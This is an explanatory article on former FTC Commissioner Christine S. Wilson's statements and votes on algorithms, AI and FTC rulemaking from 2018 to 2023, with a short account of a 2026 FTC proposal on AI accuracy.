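# Christine S. Wilson on algorithms, artificial intelligence and FTC enforcement

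## Who is Christine Wilson, and did she speak at the FTC's 2018 hearing on AI?

Christine S. Wilson is an American antitrust lawyer and a Republican who served on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, from September 26, 2018 to March 31, 2023. As a law student at Georgetown, she clerked in the FTC's Bureau of Competition, and in 2001 and 2002 she was chief of staff to FTC Chairman Timothy Muris. She also practiced competition law at two large firms and was a senior vice president at Delta Air Lines before President Trump chose her for the Commission. She resigned in protest at the leadership of Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden.

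Seven weeks after Wilson took office, the FTC held a two-day public hearing on AI. Nothing in the published program suggests that she spoke at it. She discussed algorithms elsewhere in her first year or so, but only briefly and mostly in response to questions. She commented on AI more fully in 2022.

### How the Commission works

Five commissioners run the FTC. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They decide by majority vote whether to sue a company, settle with it or issue a rule. Any of them may publish a statement explaining a vote, alone or with colleagues. A statement has no legal force, but it is often the best evidence of what a commissioner thinks the law allows. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the printed record of a hearing in November 2018, lists four statements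 on one merger, between the retailer Staples and a wholesaler of office products. Wilson signed one with the two other Republicans, chairman Joseph Simons and Noah Phillips, and wrote another of her own. The two Democrats, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wrote one each.

The agency does most of its consumer protection work under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. Section 5 applies to AI products as it does to any other product.

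A deceptive practice is a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. For example, a company might sell an "AI tutor" by promising that a qualified teacher reviews every answer before a child sees it, when no teacher does. If parents buy the tutor partly because of that promise, the claim is deceptive even if the tutor's answers are good.

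A practice can be unfair without being deceptive if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. For example, a hypothetical budgeting app might use AI to move money between a customer's accounts and occasionally empty the one that pays the rent. The resulting late fees would be the injury, and customers could not reasonably avoid them if the app gave no warning and had no off switch. Weighing the benefits is harder because the app may save most of its users money, and the FTC would have to show that those savings do not outweigh the losses. The cost of a fix would probably matter too. Wilson told the Senate Commerce Committee that in data security cases, the FTC does not expect companies to spend without limit and often alleges that the company could have fixed the vulnerability at little or no cost.

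### The hearing at Howard University

In September 2018 Simons opened a series called Hearings on Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century, to find out whether the agency was keeping pace with changes in the economy. The seventh session, held at Howard University School of Law in Washington on November 13 and 14, covered algorithms, AI and predictive analytics (software that forecasts behavior from past data). The FTC wanted to learn how companies used these tools, what ethical and consumer protection problems they raised, and how they affected competition.

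The first day began with an introduction to the technology and an address by Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania. A panel on real-world uses followed, with speakers from Experian, Visa and Adobe, then one on ethics, with speakers from Google, Mastercard and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The day's last panel, on consumer protection, included the law professor Ryan Calo, Jeremy Gillula of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the general counsel of the background-check company Checkr. Panels on the second day covered collusion between pricing algorithms, as well as innovation and market structure. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, gave a presentation, and the program closed with a roundtable on legal and regulatory questions.

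The FTC also put 25 questions to the public, several of them about whether existing law was enough. It asked whether self-regulation and enforcement of current statutes could deal with the ethical concerns, or whether AI called for new laws. It also asked how well its own tools worked, namely the FTC Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The second governs the reports that companies use to judge people for credit, jobs and housing, and the third bans discrimination in lending. The agency also asked how well antitrust law worked, and when, if ever, a "black box" system, whose results nobody can explain, is acceptable.

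The agenda lists no commissioner as a speaker on either day. The Wilson it lists is Nathan Wilson, an FTC economist who helped moderate the panel on innovation and market structure. The index to the second day's transcript, the FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018), lists no commissioner either. Christine Wilson could still have made brief, unlisted remarks on the first day. She spoke at a different session of the series in March 2019.

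The most senior FTC official on the agenda was Bruce Hoffman, director of the Bureau of Competition, who opened the second day. Hoffman (2018), in *Competition and Consumer Protection Implications of Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Predictive Analytics*, said the agency was "in study and learning mode" and described some ways the technology might hurt competition. AI systems might one day agree on prices outright. He thought a different risk might matter sooner, in which each firm's algorithm independently learns that high prices are profitable. Together, the algorithms could produce nearly the same result as a cartel, faster or more durably than people would. The ban on price-fixing conspiracies does not apply in that case because nobody has agreed to anything. A dominant firm might also use the technology to spot and eliminate rivals before they became a threat.

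Hoffman asked what the remedy would be if each algorithm was making the most rational choice for its own company. He did not think the government should require companies to program their algorithms to make bad decisions, and he used the problem to argue for caution. He had heard the argument that AI should be regulated because nobody understands it. He said that approach might suit a regulator of a single industry but was "terrible competition policy", and that research had to come first.

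Hoffman began by stating that he spoke only for himself, and not for the Commission or any commissioner. His warning is evidence of the mood among senior staff in 2018, but not of the views of Wilson or the rest of the Commission's Republican majority, even though she later opposed new FTC rules that covered algorithms.

### What Wilson told the Senate

Two weeks later, on November 27, 2018, all five commissioners testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. Wilson's opening statement was about health care, specifically bogus treatments for opioid addiction and drug makers that misuse safety programs to keep generic competitors out. AI came up in a question from Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, who asked how to reconcile data minimization (collecting no more data than a service needs) with big data analytics and AI. Wilson replied that the FTC was exploring these topics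 in its hearings and would keep thinking about them, and she spent the rest of her answer on rulemaking.

Wilson had firmer views on privacy. She wanted Congress to pass a federal privacy law because technology had outpaced existing protections. Her example was HIPAA, the health privacy statute, which covers records in a doctor's office but not the medical data a Fitbit collects. The law she described would let the FTC fine companies for a first violation, which Section 5 does not. It would extend the agency's reach to nonprofits and common carriers such as telephone companies, and override conflicting state laws. It would also let the FTC write rules, but only "targeted" ones that filled in details after Congress had settled the main trade-offs.

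The senators then sent written questions. Wilson's replies date from 2019, since they cite events of that February, and they contain her most direct statement on AI from this period. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to supply information for a study. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether the FTC would use this power to find out how algorithms and "black-box A.I. systems" work and what biases shape them. Wilson replied that these "are important topics of study" and listed what the agency had already done: a 2016 report on big data, a 2017 paper on algorithms and collusion with the Justice Department, and the hearing at Howard. She said she would encourage the Commission to keep up with developments, using 6(b) studies "when appropriate", but she did not promise the study Blumenthal wanted or give her own view on bias.

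Several other replies matter for AI only by implication. Senator John Thune asked whether Congress should clarify what "substantial injury" means in the unfairness test. Wilson said no, because neither the Commission nor the courts had struggled with the term. She read it broadly, to include damage to a reputation and unwanted intrusion as well as financial and physical harm. She cited FTC cases, none of them about AI, over the exposure of people's Prozac use and over webcams that spied on people in their bedrooms. On this reading, a company could not defend an AI product just by showing that nobody had lost money. The other two parts of the unfairness test would still apply, and Wilson cared about them. She also warned that new regulations can stifle innovation or entrench dominant companies.

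In a brief written answer, Wilson agreed that privacy law should account for disparate harms to particular communities. She cited the special statutes for children's, financial and health data, and added that the two credit laws already protect people against unlawful discrimination. She did not claim that Section 5 does the same.

Wilson also showed early signs of resisting broad rules. She told Senator Jerry Moran that the FTC was not seeking general power to write rules under a statute as broad as Section 5 through the quick procedure that most agencies use. She wrote to Blumenthal that the FTC should judge non-compete clauses case by case. She also said that the basic principles of antitrust were the same for high-technology industries as for any other, though the cases were often more complex and might call for outside experts.

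It is hard to tell how much of the wording is Wilson's. Her replies about children's apps share whole sentences with Slaughter's, so FTC staff probably drafted material for more than one commissioner. Wilson put her name to the answers, so they are fair evidence of positions she accepted, though any single phrase is weak evidence of her views.

### Brookings, October 2019

By the fall of 2019 Wilson was speaking more freely. On October 28 she and Slaughter discussed privacy at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. In the transcript, *The Role of the Federal Trade Commission in Privacy and Beyond* (2019), Wilson says that she favored light regulation and had needed months to accept that a federal privacy law was necessary. She changed her mind partly because consumers could not see what companies did with their data, and partly because the FTC had, in her words, "found the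 edges" of its authority in this area.

The main disagreement of the afternoon was over the limits of the FTC's authority. Earlier that year the Commission had settled a privacy case against Facebook, with Wilson in favor and Slaughter dissenting. Slaughter had wanted limits on what the company could collect, use and share. Wilson agreed that such limits were desirable but doubted that the FTC could impose them under current law, and she did not want to "legislate for an entire industry through this settlement". She also thought that users needed help at once, and that a lawsuit might take years and win less. Slaughter replied that nobody knows the limits of the agency's authority until a court has ruled on them, and that the FTC should not impose limits on itself that the law does not contain. Both were talking about personal data in general, but the same disagreement arises whenever someone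 proposes to use an old statute against a new technology.

Algorithms came up near the end, when Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, who had been on the closing roundtable at Howard the year before, asked how the FTC would deal with algorithmic bias. She asked what jurisdiction it would have and whether opaque systems would make it harder to find disparate impact (unequal harm to a protected group from a neutral rule, whether or not anyone intended it). Wilson replied in two sentences that the FTC had looked at these issues in its big data report and had brought cases over conduct that could keep people from getting credit or an apartment. She did not address jurisdiction before handing over to Slaughter.

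Slaughter gave a fuller answer at Brookings. She counted biased algorithmic decisions about credit, housing and jobs among the "data abuses" she wanted the agency to pursue, and called the harm real and material. Wilson then added that this was the upshot of the federal housing department's case against Facebook, "which is concerning". Wilson plainly saw discrimination by algorithm as a problem, but she did not say whether she thought the FTC could act against it under Section 5.

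Wilson made one other remark at the same event that bears on AI, although she did not use the term. She observed that pieces of data that are harmless separately can reveal something very sensitive once a company combines them, as when a shopper's purchases show that she is pregnant. She thought privacy legislation should address this.

### The staff guidance of April 2020

The FTC's next general statement on AI came from its staff on April 8, 2020, when Andrew Smith, director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, published advice for companies on the agency's business blog, according to Seyfarth's *FTC Consumer Protection Director Provides Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Smith cited the Howard hearing and asked that AI tools be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound", with someone accountable for them. He leaned toward yes on the hearing's question of whether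 current law is sufficient. The agency had already used its power over unfair and deceptive practices against injuries from AI and automated decisions, and he thought existing laws offered useful lessons. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update FTC Provides Guidance on Use of AI and Algorithms* (2020) also reported that automated decision-making was not new to the FTC.

Much of the advice followed from the deception test. Smith warned companies about fake dating profiles, chatbots that mislead people about what they are dealing with, and collecting data for AI under false pretenses. Other advice went beyond what the law clearly requires. He told companies to explain their reasons when they deny someone something of value because of an algorithm, and to disclose the key factors behind any risk scores they assign to consumers. Wiley Connect's *FTC Flags Key Issues Agency is Watching in Artificial Intelligence*,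 a law firm's commentary, pointed out that such duties exist in credit law but that their basis in general FTC law was unclear. The firm also stressed that Smith's post was not an official Commission report, so, like Hoffman's speech, it cannot be taken as a statement of Wilson's views.

Smith urged companies to test their algorithms rigorously for bias and cited the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Slaughter had been pressing the FTC to act against data abuses even where no such statute applied, and Wiley Connect noted that Smith did not directly address her argument.

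## What did she say about the benefits and risks of AI?

Wilson's fullest remarks on AI in general date from 2022. In February she gave an interview to the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and in June she wrote a separate statement on an FTC report about using AI to combat harmful online content. On both occasions, the dangers she named had more to do with civil liberties than with consumers losing money.

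### The Chamber of Commerce interview

Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology center interviewed Wilson on February 14, 2022, about privacy, AI and changes in how the FTC worked, and the Chamber published a summary with quotations (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). Wilson said that AI "can shrink the time and cost of executing complex tasks" and can help industries rethink how they combine information, analyze data and make decisions, but that it also "carries with it potential pitfalls". These remarks were fairly standard for an official in 2022, and the quotations include no figures or products to support them.

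As an example of a pitfall, she said that facial recognition might infringe rights under the First and Fourth Amendments, especially if someone used it without a warrant against American citizens. The First Amendment protects speech and assembly, and the Fourth bars unreasonable searches. Police could use facial recognition to list everyone at a protest, for example, and people who knew this might stay at home. Police could also follow one person from camera to camera across a city without a warrant.

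Both amendments restrain the government, whereas Section 5, the FTC's main consumer protection law, applies to businesses. The FTC could not sue a police department for scanning a crowd. It could at most pursue the company that supplied the software, and it would have to show that the company's own conduct was unfair or deceptive. So Section 5 does not cover Wilson's example very well.

Wilson added that leading technology companies had announced a moratorium on developing or selling facial recognition until there was a federal standard. For many of them, she said, the prospect of mass surveillance, racial profiling and human rights abuses had outweighed the benefits. In the published quotations, she offers the companies' decision as evidence that the risks were serious and does not criticize it, but she does not call for a ban or say what a federal standard should contain.

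A law firm's account of the same interview gives a different impression. Bryan, Fath and Soltys (2022), in *Early FTC Action in 2022 on Data Privacy, Facial Recognition and AI*, report that Wilson rejected the idea of regulating either technology. They say she described both as new and needing room to grow without government interference, and said that agencies like the FTC could meanwhile use their limited authority under Section 5 to watch for abuses. They present this as an application of her general view that most markets work best when left alone. She made an exception for personal data, as she had at Brookings in 2019, but by their account she did not make a similar one for AI.

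Bryan and colleagues only paraphrase Wilson on AI, so even "limited" may be their word. They also write that she advocated a privacy law without a private right of action (a right for individuals to sue under the statute). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes her as wary of abusive class actions, but also as saying "There isn't one right way to handle private rights of action and preemption" (preemption means federal law overriding state law). She urged Congress to consider the many possible combinations and pick one. The lawyers seem to have turned a leaning into a firm position, and they may have done the same with her remarks on AI.

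The Chamber's summary is also selective, with only a few sentences on AI. Wilson may well have said something against regulation that the Chamber left out, though a business lobby would have had little reason to omit it. The two accounts are compatible, since someone can fear warrantless facial recognition and still think new regulation of the whole technology would be premature. Wilson probably did favor leaving AI to existing law for the time being, but she was more worried about its risks than the law firm's account suggests.

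### What the FTC told Congress

In the 2021 appropriations act, Congress told the FTC to examine how AI could help "identify, remove, or take any other appropriate action necessary to address" online harms. These included scams, fake reviews, illegal drug sales, sexual exploitation, hate crimes, harassment and misinformation aimed at elections. Congress also wanted the agency to recommend laws that could advance this use of AI.

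The FTC published its report, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, on June 16, 2022. Its main author was Michael Atleson of the Bureau of Consumer Protection. In announcing it, the agency urged "great caution" about relying on AI as a policy solution. Congress had asked how to encourage the technology, but large platforms were already using these tools, so the FTC suggested that lawmakers concentrate on keeping the tools from doing additional harm.

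The agency's first reason for caution was that the tools make too many mistakes. According to a legal alert on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' commentary, the FTC found AI effective when a system can recognize the harm without context, as with child sexual abuse images or illegal goods for sale. Fraud and fake reviews are harder to detect because a fake review may read exactly like a real one. Systems also tend to miss new harms that were absent from their training data, and people can evade them with typos and euphemisms.

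Mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. A tool that traces networks of bad actors might wrongly flag members of a marginalized community who use protected channels to discuss an authoritarian government. The FTC gave examples of AI tools that had discriminated against protected groups, and of tools that had blocked too much and so reduced freedom of expression. It also pointed out that making tools more accurate requires more data, which gives companies a reason to watch people more closely.

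The Commission voted 4–1 to send the report to Congress. Wilson joined the three Democrats: Khan, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, who had recently become a commissioner. Noah Phillips, the other Republican, dissented.

Looking beyond content filters, Khan (2022) said in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation* that nearly all the harms on Congress's list were older than the internet, but that newer technologies seemed to amplify many of them, "including sometimes by design". She wanted the agency to study the business models behind this amplification.

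### Wilson's concurring statement

Wilson opened her statement with an appeal to "more speech", the First Amendment principle that people should answer false or hateful speech instead of having the government silence it. In *United States v. Alvarez*, a case about a man who lied about winning a medal, a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true".

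Her main point in favor of the report was its advice on legislation. According to an account of the Commission's meeting on JD Supra, she strongly supported the conclusion that Congress should avoid laws that require or pressure companies to use AI to detect harmful content. The appeal to "more speech" fits this conclusion well. If a platform faces penalties for every harmful post it misses and has only an imprecise filter, the safe course is to remove anything doubtful, including a good deal of lawful speech. A platform that freely chooses to do this is exercising its own judgment, but under a legal mandate the government would be responsible for some of the lost speech.

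Wilson also objected, mainly to the report's discussion of misinformation. One objection concerned "prebunking", or warning people about a misleading claim before they come across it, which the FTC had described as effective. According to the legal alert on JD Supra, Wilson and Phillips both pointed out that prebunking might raise free-speech problems when a claim may be false but nobody can verify that it is.

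Warning people about a wrong polling date is easy to justify, since anyone can look up the right one. An official campaign to prebunk a theory about where a new disease came from is much harder to justify while scientists still disagree, because the warning would come before the debate and might turn out to be wrong. Wilson's objection seems strongest when the government issues the warning. It is weaker against a platform that voluntarily adds a notice, since a notice is more speech and leaves the original claim in place.

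Her vote is weak evidence of what she thought of the report's other findings, because commissioners can vote to release a staff report without agreeing with all of it, and Wilson wrote separately because she disagreed with parts of it. The National Law Review's *A Full Plate* (2022), a law firm's summary of the meeting, groups her with the Democrats as expressing concern about data collection, discriminatory software and privacy. The more detailed account on JD Supra distinguishes between the commissioners' views and, for Wilson, mentions only her doubts about misinformation and her opposition to mandates.

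### Phillips's dissent and Slaughter's reply

Phillips also broadly agreed that Congress should be cautious, but he voted no because of how the agency had reached that conclusion. "I do not believe we conducted the requisite study," he wrote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms Did Not...* (2022). Congress had given the FTC twelve months, and he thought the agency had used them for "a kind of literature review" when it should have interviewed or surveyed the companies and people who use AI against online harms. He also complained about how often the FTC cited itself.

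This is hard to reconcile with Khan's remarks, in which she thanked the staff for "extensive interviews with stakeholders, including government partners". Both commissioners could be right if the staff had spoken mostly to officials and researchers. The legal alert on JD Supra describes the complaint more narrowly, as a failure to ask any internet platform how well its tools worked. That would be a serious gap in a study of whether the tools work, since the platforms run them and have much of the evidence. The platforms also have an interest in making their tools look good.

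Phillips's other major criticism was that the report lacked a serious cost-benefit analysis. According to the alert, the FTC sometimes judged AI tools ineffective because they had not eliminated harmful content completely. Suppose an AI filter catches 80 of every 100 fraudulent advertisements, while human moderators catch 60 at several times the cost. It would be odd to call the filter a failure because it misses 20. Phillips's objection to the report's reasoning is fair, though it does not show that Congress should have required the tools.

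The alert describes a further criticism, that companies might expose themselves to FTC enforcement by following the report's advice to have humans oversee AI. In 2021 the FTC sued OpenX under the federal law on children's online privacy. OpenX, an advertising exchange, used human reviewers to classify websites. The reviewers made mistakes, but their involvement gave the company the "actual knowledge" that the FTC needed to obtain civil penalties. OpenX might have paid nothing if its system had been fully automated.

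The alert attributes these criticisms to both Wilson and Phillips. She may have shared some of them, since she listed disagreements with the report. But Broadband Breakfast attributes the complaints about outside input and cost-benefit analysis to Phillips alone, and the JD Supra account of the meeting attributes the objection to the study's inputs to him, not Wilson. The concern about prebunking is the only criticism that the alert traces specifically to both commissioners' statements.

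According to JD Supra's summary of the meeting, Slaughter disagreed with Phillips's concerns about the study and stressed the discriminatory outcomes that AI can produce, a worry she had also raised at Brookings in 2019. This does not really answer Phillips, because whether AI discriminates is a separate question from whether the FTC studied it well. Bedoya took a middle position, describing some good uses of machine learning but warning that tools for processing language can go wrong.

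The four commissioners who voted for the report therefore had different concerns. Slaughter was worried about discrimination, while Wilson was worried that Congress might push companies into using AI to police speech. They could both oppose a mandate from Congress and still disagree about what, if anything, the FTC should do about companies that already used these tools.

### The 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

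Free speech became an issue again in July 2026, three years after Wilson left, when the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about accuracy in AI systems. The FTC argued that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers for undisclosed ideological ends, because consumers reasonably expect accuracy and objectivity. It also suggested that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and named Colorado's AI act as one that appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argued that the FTC may police commercial speech, such as advertising, but that most AI answers are not commercial speech. They said the agency cannot enforce a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective. They cited Timothy Muris, Wilson's former boss, who as FTC chairman in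 2004 declined to act on a petition against Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he would have had to evaluate the news itself. The Future of Free Speech (2026), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, accused the FTC of condemning state efforts to dictate AI output and then claiming the same power for the federal government. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) shared the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state laws but doubted that the agency could prove deception, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic warn users that answers may be wrong. Neither TechFreedom nor ICLE wanted to exempt AI companies from Section 5. ICLE accepted that the FTC could sue over false advertising claims about an AI product, and Szóka and colleagues thought a chatbot might deceive people if it recommended products because of a hidden financial interest.

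## Why did she oppose FTC rules and broader investigations that covered algorithms?

Wilson voted against two efforts by the FTC under Khan to do more about algorithms. In September 2021 she opposed a resolution that made it easier for staff to investigate algorithmic bias. In August 2022 she opposed the first step toward rules on how companies use personal data, including in automated decisions. Both measures passed 3–2. She objected mostly to the procedure, and did not argue either time that algorithms were harmless. In 2022 she also objected to the FTC acting while Congress was working on a privacy law that she supported.

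### The 2021 resolutions

Many FTC investigations depend on compulsory process, meaning legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. Under federal law, the Commission must first pass a resolution authorizing the demands, and a commissioner must then sign each one. Some resolutions cover a single investigation, while omnibus resolutions can cover a whole subject area for years.

Suppose FTC staff hear that a tenant-screening company's software gives Black applicants unfairly low scores. They would need a majority vote of the Commission to demand the company's records, unless an omnibus resolution already covered the subject, in which case they would need only one commissioner's signature.

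On September 14, 2021, the FTC announced eight omnibus resolutions that would last ten years, in addition to seven it had adopted in July. One covered bias in algorithms and biometrics (measurements of the body, such as face scans). Others covered children, veterans, manipulative website design and monopolization. The agency said it had to work faster because companies were filing a record number of mergers for review. Khan, Slaughter and Chopra voted for the resolutions, and Wilson and Phillips voted against them.

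Phillips and Wilson (2021) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* that taking the full Commission out of the decision would do almost nothing to make investigations more effective, but would leave more room for mistakes, overreach, cost overruns and political motives. They also said Congress had given this power to the Commission, not to a single commissioner or the staff.

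Khan (2021), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan Joined by Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, replied that a commissioner still had to sign every demand, that commissioners could ask for briefings, and that the FTC could not bring a case without a majority. The agency already had 56 omnibus resolutions when Khan arrived, including some that the dissenters had supported and one that covered any product or service sold to older Americans. Phillips and Wilson answered that the earlier resolutions were generally much narrower, and that nearly all of them applied only to consumer protection, where investigations tend to be simpler and cheaper than in antitrust.

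Khan's point about the majority vote only partly answers the dissent, because that vote comes late, and a demand for years of records can cost a company a lot even if the FTC never sues. But the old vote did little to limit investigations either, since the three Democrats could have approved any they wanted. Wilson and Phillips mainly lost early notice of investigations and a chance to argue about their scope. They may have kept some influence over the demands. They wrote that the chair, or a commissioner the chair had chosen, could now approve a demand alone. But according to the FTC, its secretary's office assigns demands to commissioners, typically in rotation or by availability. If the office kept to that practice, Wilson would have reviewed some herself.

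The dissent is also weaker on algorithms than on mergers, because algorithmic bias is mostly a consumer protection matter, and the dissenters thought omnibus resolutions did less harm in that area. They could still object that the resolution was too broad. Khan described it as covering "bias in algorithms and biometrics", but the dissenters listed it as covering conduct related to "any algorithm or biometrics", which could include almost any company that uses software.

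Khan wrote that "black-box algorithms" were enabling discrimination. Phillips and Wilson did not dispute this, and they named algorithms only in a footnote. Their statement is therefore evidence of how Wilson thought the FTC should authorize investigations, but not of whether she thought it should investigate biased software. She probably thought it should in some cases, since according to one law firm, she said five months later that the agency could use Section 5 to watch for abuses of AI.

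### The 2022 advance notice

In December 2021 the FTC published its regulatory plan. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC announces ambitious rulemaking agenda that includes UDAP rules* (2021), the agency was considering whether a rule would help ensure that algorithmic decision-making "does not result in unlawful discrimination". Wilson dissented from the plan as a whole, saying it laid the foundation for "an avalanche of problematic rulemakings".

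The FTC took its first formal step toward a rule in August 2022 by publishing an advance notice, which an agency uses to put questions to the public before it proposes any rule. The notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), defines "commercial surveillance" as the business of collecting, analyzing and profiting from information about people. Twelve of its 95 questions are about automated decisions and eight are about discrimination.

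The agency asked how common errors were in automated decisions, whether they were inevitable, and what companies could do about them without new rules. It asked whether companies should have to certify that their systems met standards of accuracy and reliability, and who should set the standards. It also asked whether it should forbid or limit some systems, what would replace them, and whether the replacements would make fewer mistakes. Two questions were about legal obstacles to rules on personalized services and targeted advertising, namely the First Amendment and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for much of what their users post.

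The FTC asked how to measure discrimination and whether to bar any system that produced it, whatever data the system used. It also asked about proxies, which are neutral facts that stand in for a protected trait. Its examples included lenders' use of applicants' education, which might disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges. It asked whether to protect groups that current law does not, such as homeless people and rural residents. It also asked whether its power over unfair practices allowed it to write antidiscrimination rules.

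### Wilson's reasons for voting no

Wilson's main reason was her concern for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bill for a national privacy law. She feared that the bill's opponents would use the notice as an excuse to stop it. Millar and Marshall (2022) report her concern that the notice could undermine efforts to pass such a law, and she later said that this was perhaps what troubled her most. A House committee had approved the bill 53–2 on July 20, three weeks before the FTC's vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022).

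She also objected that the public would have less say in rulemaking than before. The FTC writes rules against widespread unfair or deceptive practices under Section 18 of the FTC Act, which requires more steps than most agencies must take. People affected by a proposed rule have a right to a hearing on disputed facts, and sometimes to cross-examine witnesses. A presiding officer runs the hearing and makes recommendations.

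In July 2021 the Democratic majority changed the FTC's procedures for these steps without asking for public comment. Wilson and Phillips (2021) wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Christine S. Wilson and Noah Joshua Phillips* that the chair would now choose the presiding officer, a job that had belonged to the chief administrative law judge. The Commission would set the hearing's agenda and decide who could testify. Staff would no longer have to publish a report analyzing the evidence, and the public could no longer comment on that report or on the presiding officer's recommendations. Slaughter, joined by Khan and Chopra, defended the changes as a way to remove "extraneous and onerous procedures".

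For a rule on algorithms, the loss of the staff report would probably have mattered most. Much of the evidence would be technical, such as error rates and tests for bias, and outside experts could have used the report to check the staff's reading of it before the rule became final. But the process still included a hearing, and the public could still comment on both the advance notice and the proposed rule. The changes made the process less open, though probably still more open than at most agencies.

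Wilson also objected that the FTC lacked evidence that many of the practices were widespread. Section 18 requires a rule to address "prevalent" unfair or deceptive practices. In *Rule-A-Palooza* (Wilson, 2023), a speech she gave a month before she left the FTC, she complained that the notice presented practices as clearly unlawful although they went far beyond what the agency had dealt with in its cases. She asked whether "sensational news stories" could justify a rule against legal practices that the agency had never challenged.

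The notice does rely on journalism. For its claim that some employers' systems had learned to prefer men, it cites a Reuters story about a recruiting tool that Amazon had already scrapped. The story is good evidence that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. However, the FTC's first question about automated decisions was how common errors were, and its first about discrimination was how common discrimination was. A request for evidence seems a reasonable place to start. Wilson's criticism would have been much stronger against a proposed rule that relied on the same sources.

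Her last reason was that courts were becoming less willing to let agencies exceed their powers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to win money for consumers, as it had done for decades. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes a rule with very large economic or political consequences.

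Neither case settles whether the FTC could write a privacy rule. *AMG* was about remedies in court. Wilson acknowledged in the same speech that Congress had explicitly given the FTC power to write rules on unfair or deceptive practices. She used *West Virginia* there mainly against the FTC's proposed ban on non-compete clauses, which relied on a much vaguer provision. The doctrine could still have threatened a rule that treated algorithmic discrimination as an unfair practice, because Congress had never plainly said that unfairness covers discrimination.

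Phillips attacked the notice more broadly. According to Millar and Marshall, he accused the FTC of recasting itself "as a legislature" and said the notice gave no idea of what rules might follow. Wilson later cited his dissent to support her own criticisms.

### Slaughter's case for a rule

Slaughter had wanted a privacy rule since before Khan joined the agency. She argued that suing companies one at a time had not deterred abuses of data, and that the FTC should use the powers it had until Congress passed a law. In 2021, a company that knowingly violated a Section 18 rule could be fined up to $43,792 a day, while a first violation of Section 5 carried no fine. With a rule, every company would also know in advance what it could not do, whereas a settlement binds only the company that signs it.

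She also thought that consumers could not protect themselves by reading privacy policies. The FTC cited her remarks at a 2019 hearing, where she called consent illusory because people often have to agree to get services they need. The same problem can arise with automated decisions, since someone applying for an apartment usually cannot refuse the landlord's screening software and still get the apartment. A clearer disclosure would not help that applicant much.

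Wilson agreed with much of this. The notice cites her February 2020 speech in favor of federal privacy legislation as support for its statement that consumers cannot make informed choices without meaningful information. She disagreed with Slaughter over what the FTC should do about the problem while Congress was still working on legislation.

### Why privacy was an exception for her

Wilson thought most rules did more harm than good. To explain her skepticism, she described in *Rule-A-Palooza* a low-price retailer she had represented in private practice, whose rivals used local regulations to delay its entry into California. She said that rules tend to raise prices and discourage innovation, and that they depend on a snapshot of an industry that keeps changing. She cited a study that found the FTC took more than five years on average to write a consumer protection rule. Her example of an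 outdated rule was the FTC's rule on clothing labels, which still did not recognize professional wet cleaning, a rival to dry cleaning.

She did not mention AI in this part of the speech, but her point about speed applies to it. The extended comment period on the FTC's notice closed on November 21, 2022, nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the average pace, the FTC would have issued a final rule in the second half of 2027. A rule tied to particular techniques would have been outdated by then, but a duty to test hiring software for bias could still have been useful after the technology changed.

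Wilson also blamed rulemaking for a drop in enforcement. The FTC brought 79 consumer protection actions in 2020, 32 in 2021 and 46 in 2022. But by her account, the agency unveiled its rulemaking agenda in December 2021 and began carrying it out in 2022, so most of the drop came before the agenda, and cases rose once the work began. The *AMG* decision, which took away the FTC's usual way of recovering money in April 2021, may explain more of the drop.

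She did vote for proposed rules against false earnings claims and against scammers who impersonate government agencies or businesses, because the proposals were narrow and the FTC had brought many such cases. More generally, Wilson and Phillips wrote that agencies should use rules "for the narrow purpose of addressing market failures".

In her view, privacy met that test. Her dissent from the 2022 notice described two market failures: consumers lack the information to judge what companies do with their data, and some of the harm from a company's data practices falls on people other than the company and its customers. She had been willing to consider an FTC privacy rule if Congress failed to act, but she thought the progress of the ADPPA had removed the case for one. She also worried about social media algorithms that push children toward harmful content. So she did not think competition alone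 would fix these problems.

### What the bill required of algorithms

If Wilson had objected to the duties that the FTC was considering, the ADPPA should have worried her too. The bill's text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 117-669* includes a section called "Civil Rights and Algorithms" that would have banned companies from using personal data in a way that discriminates in access to goods or services by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability.

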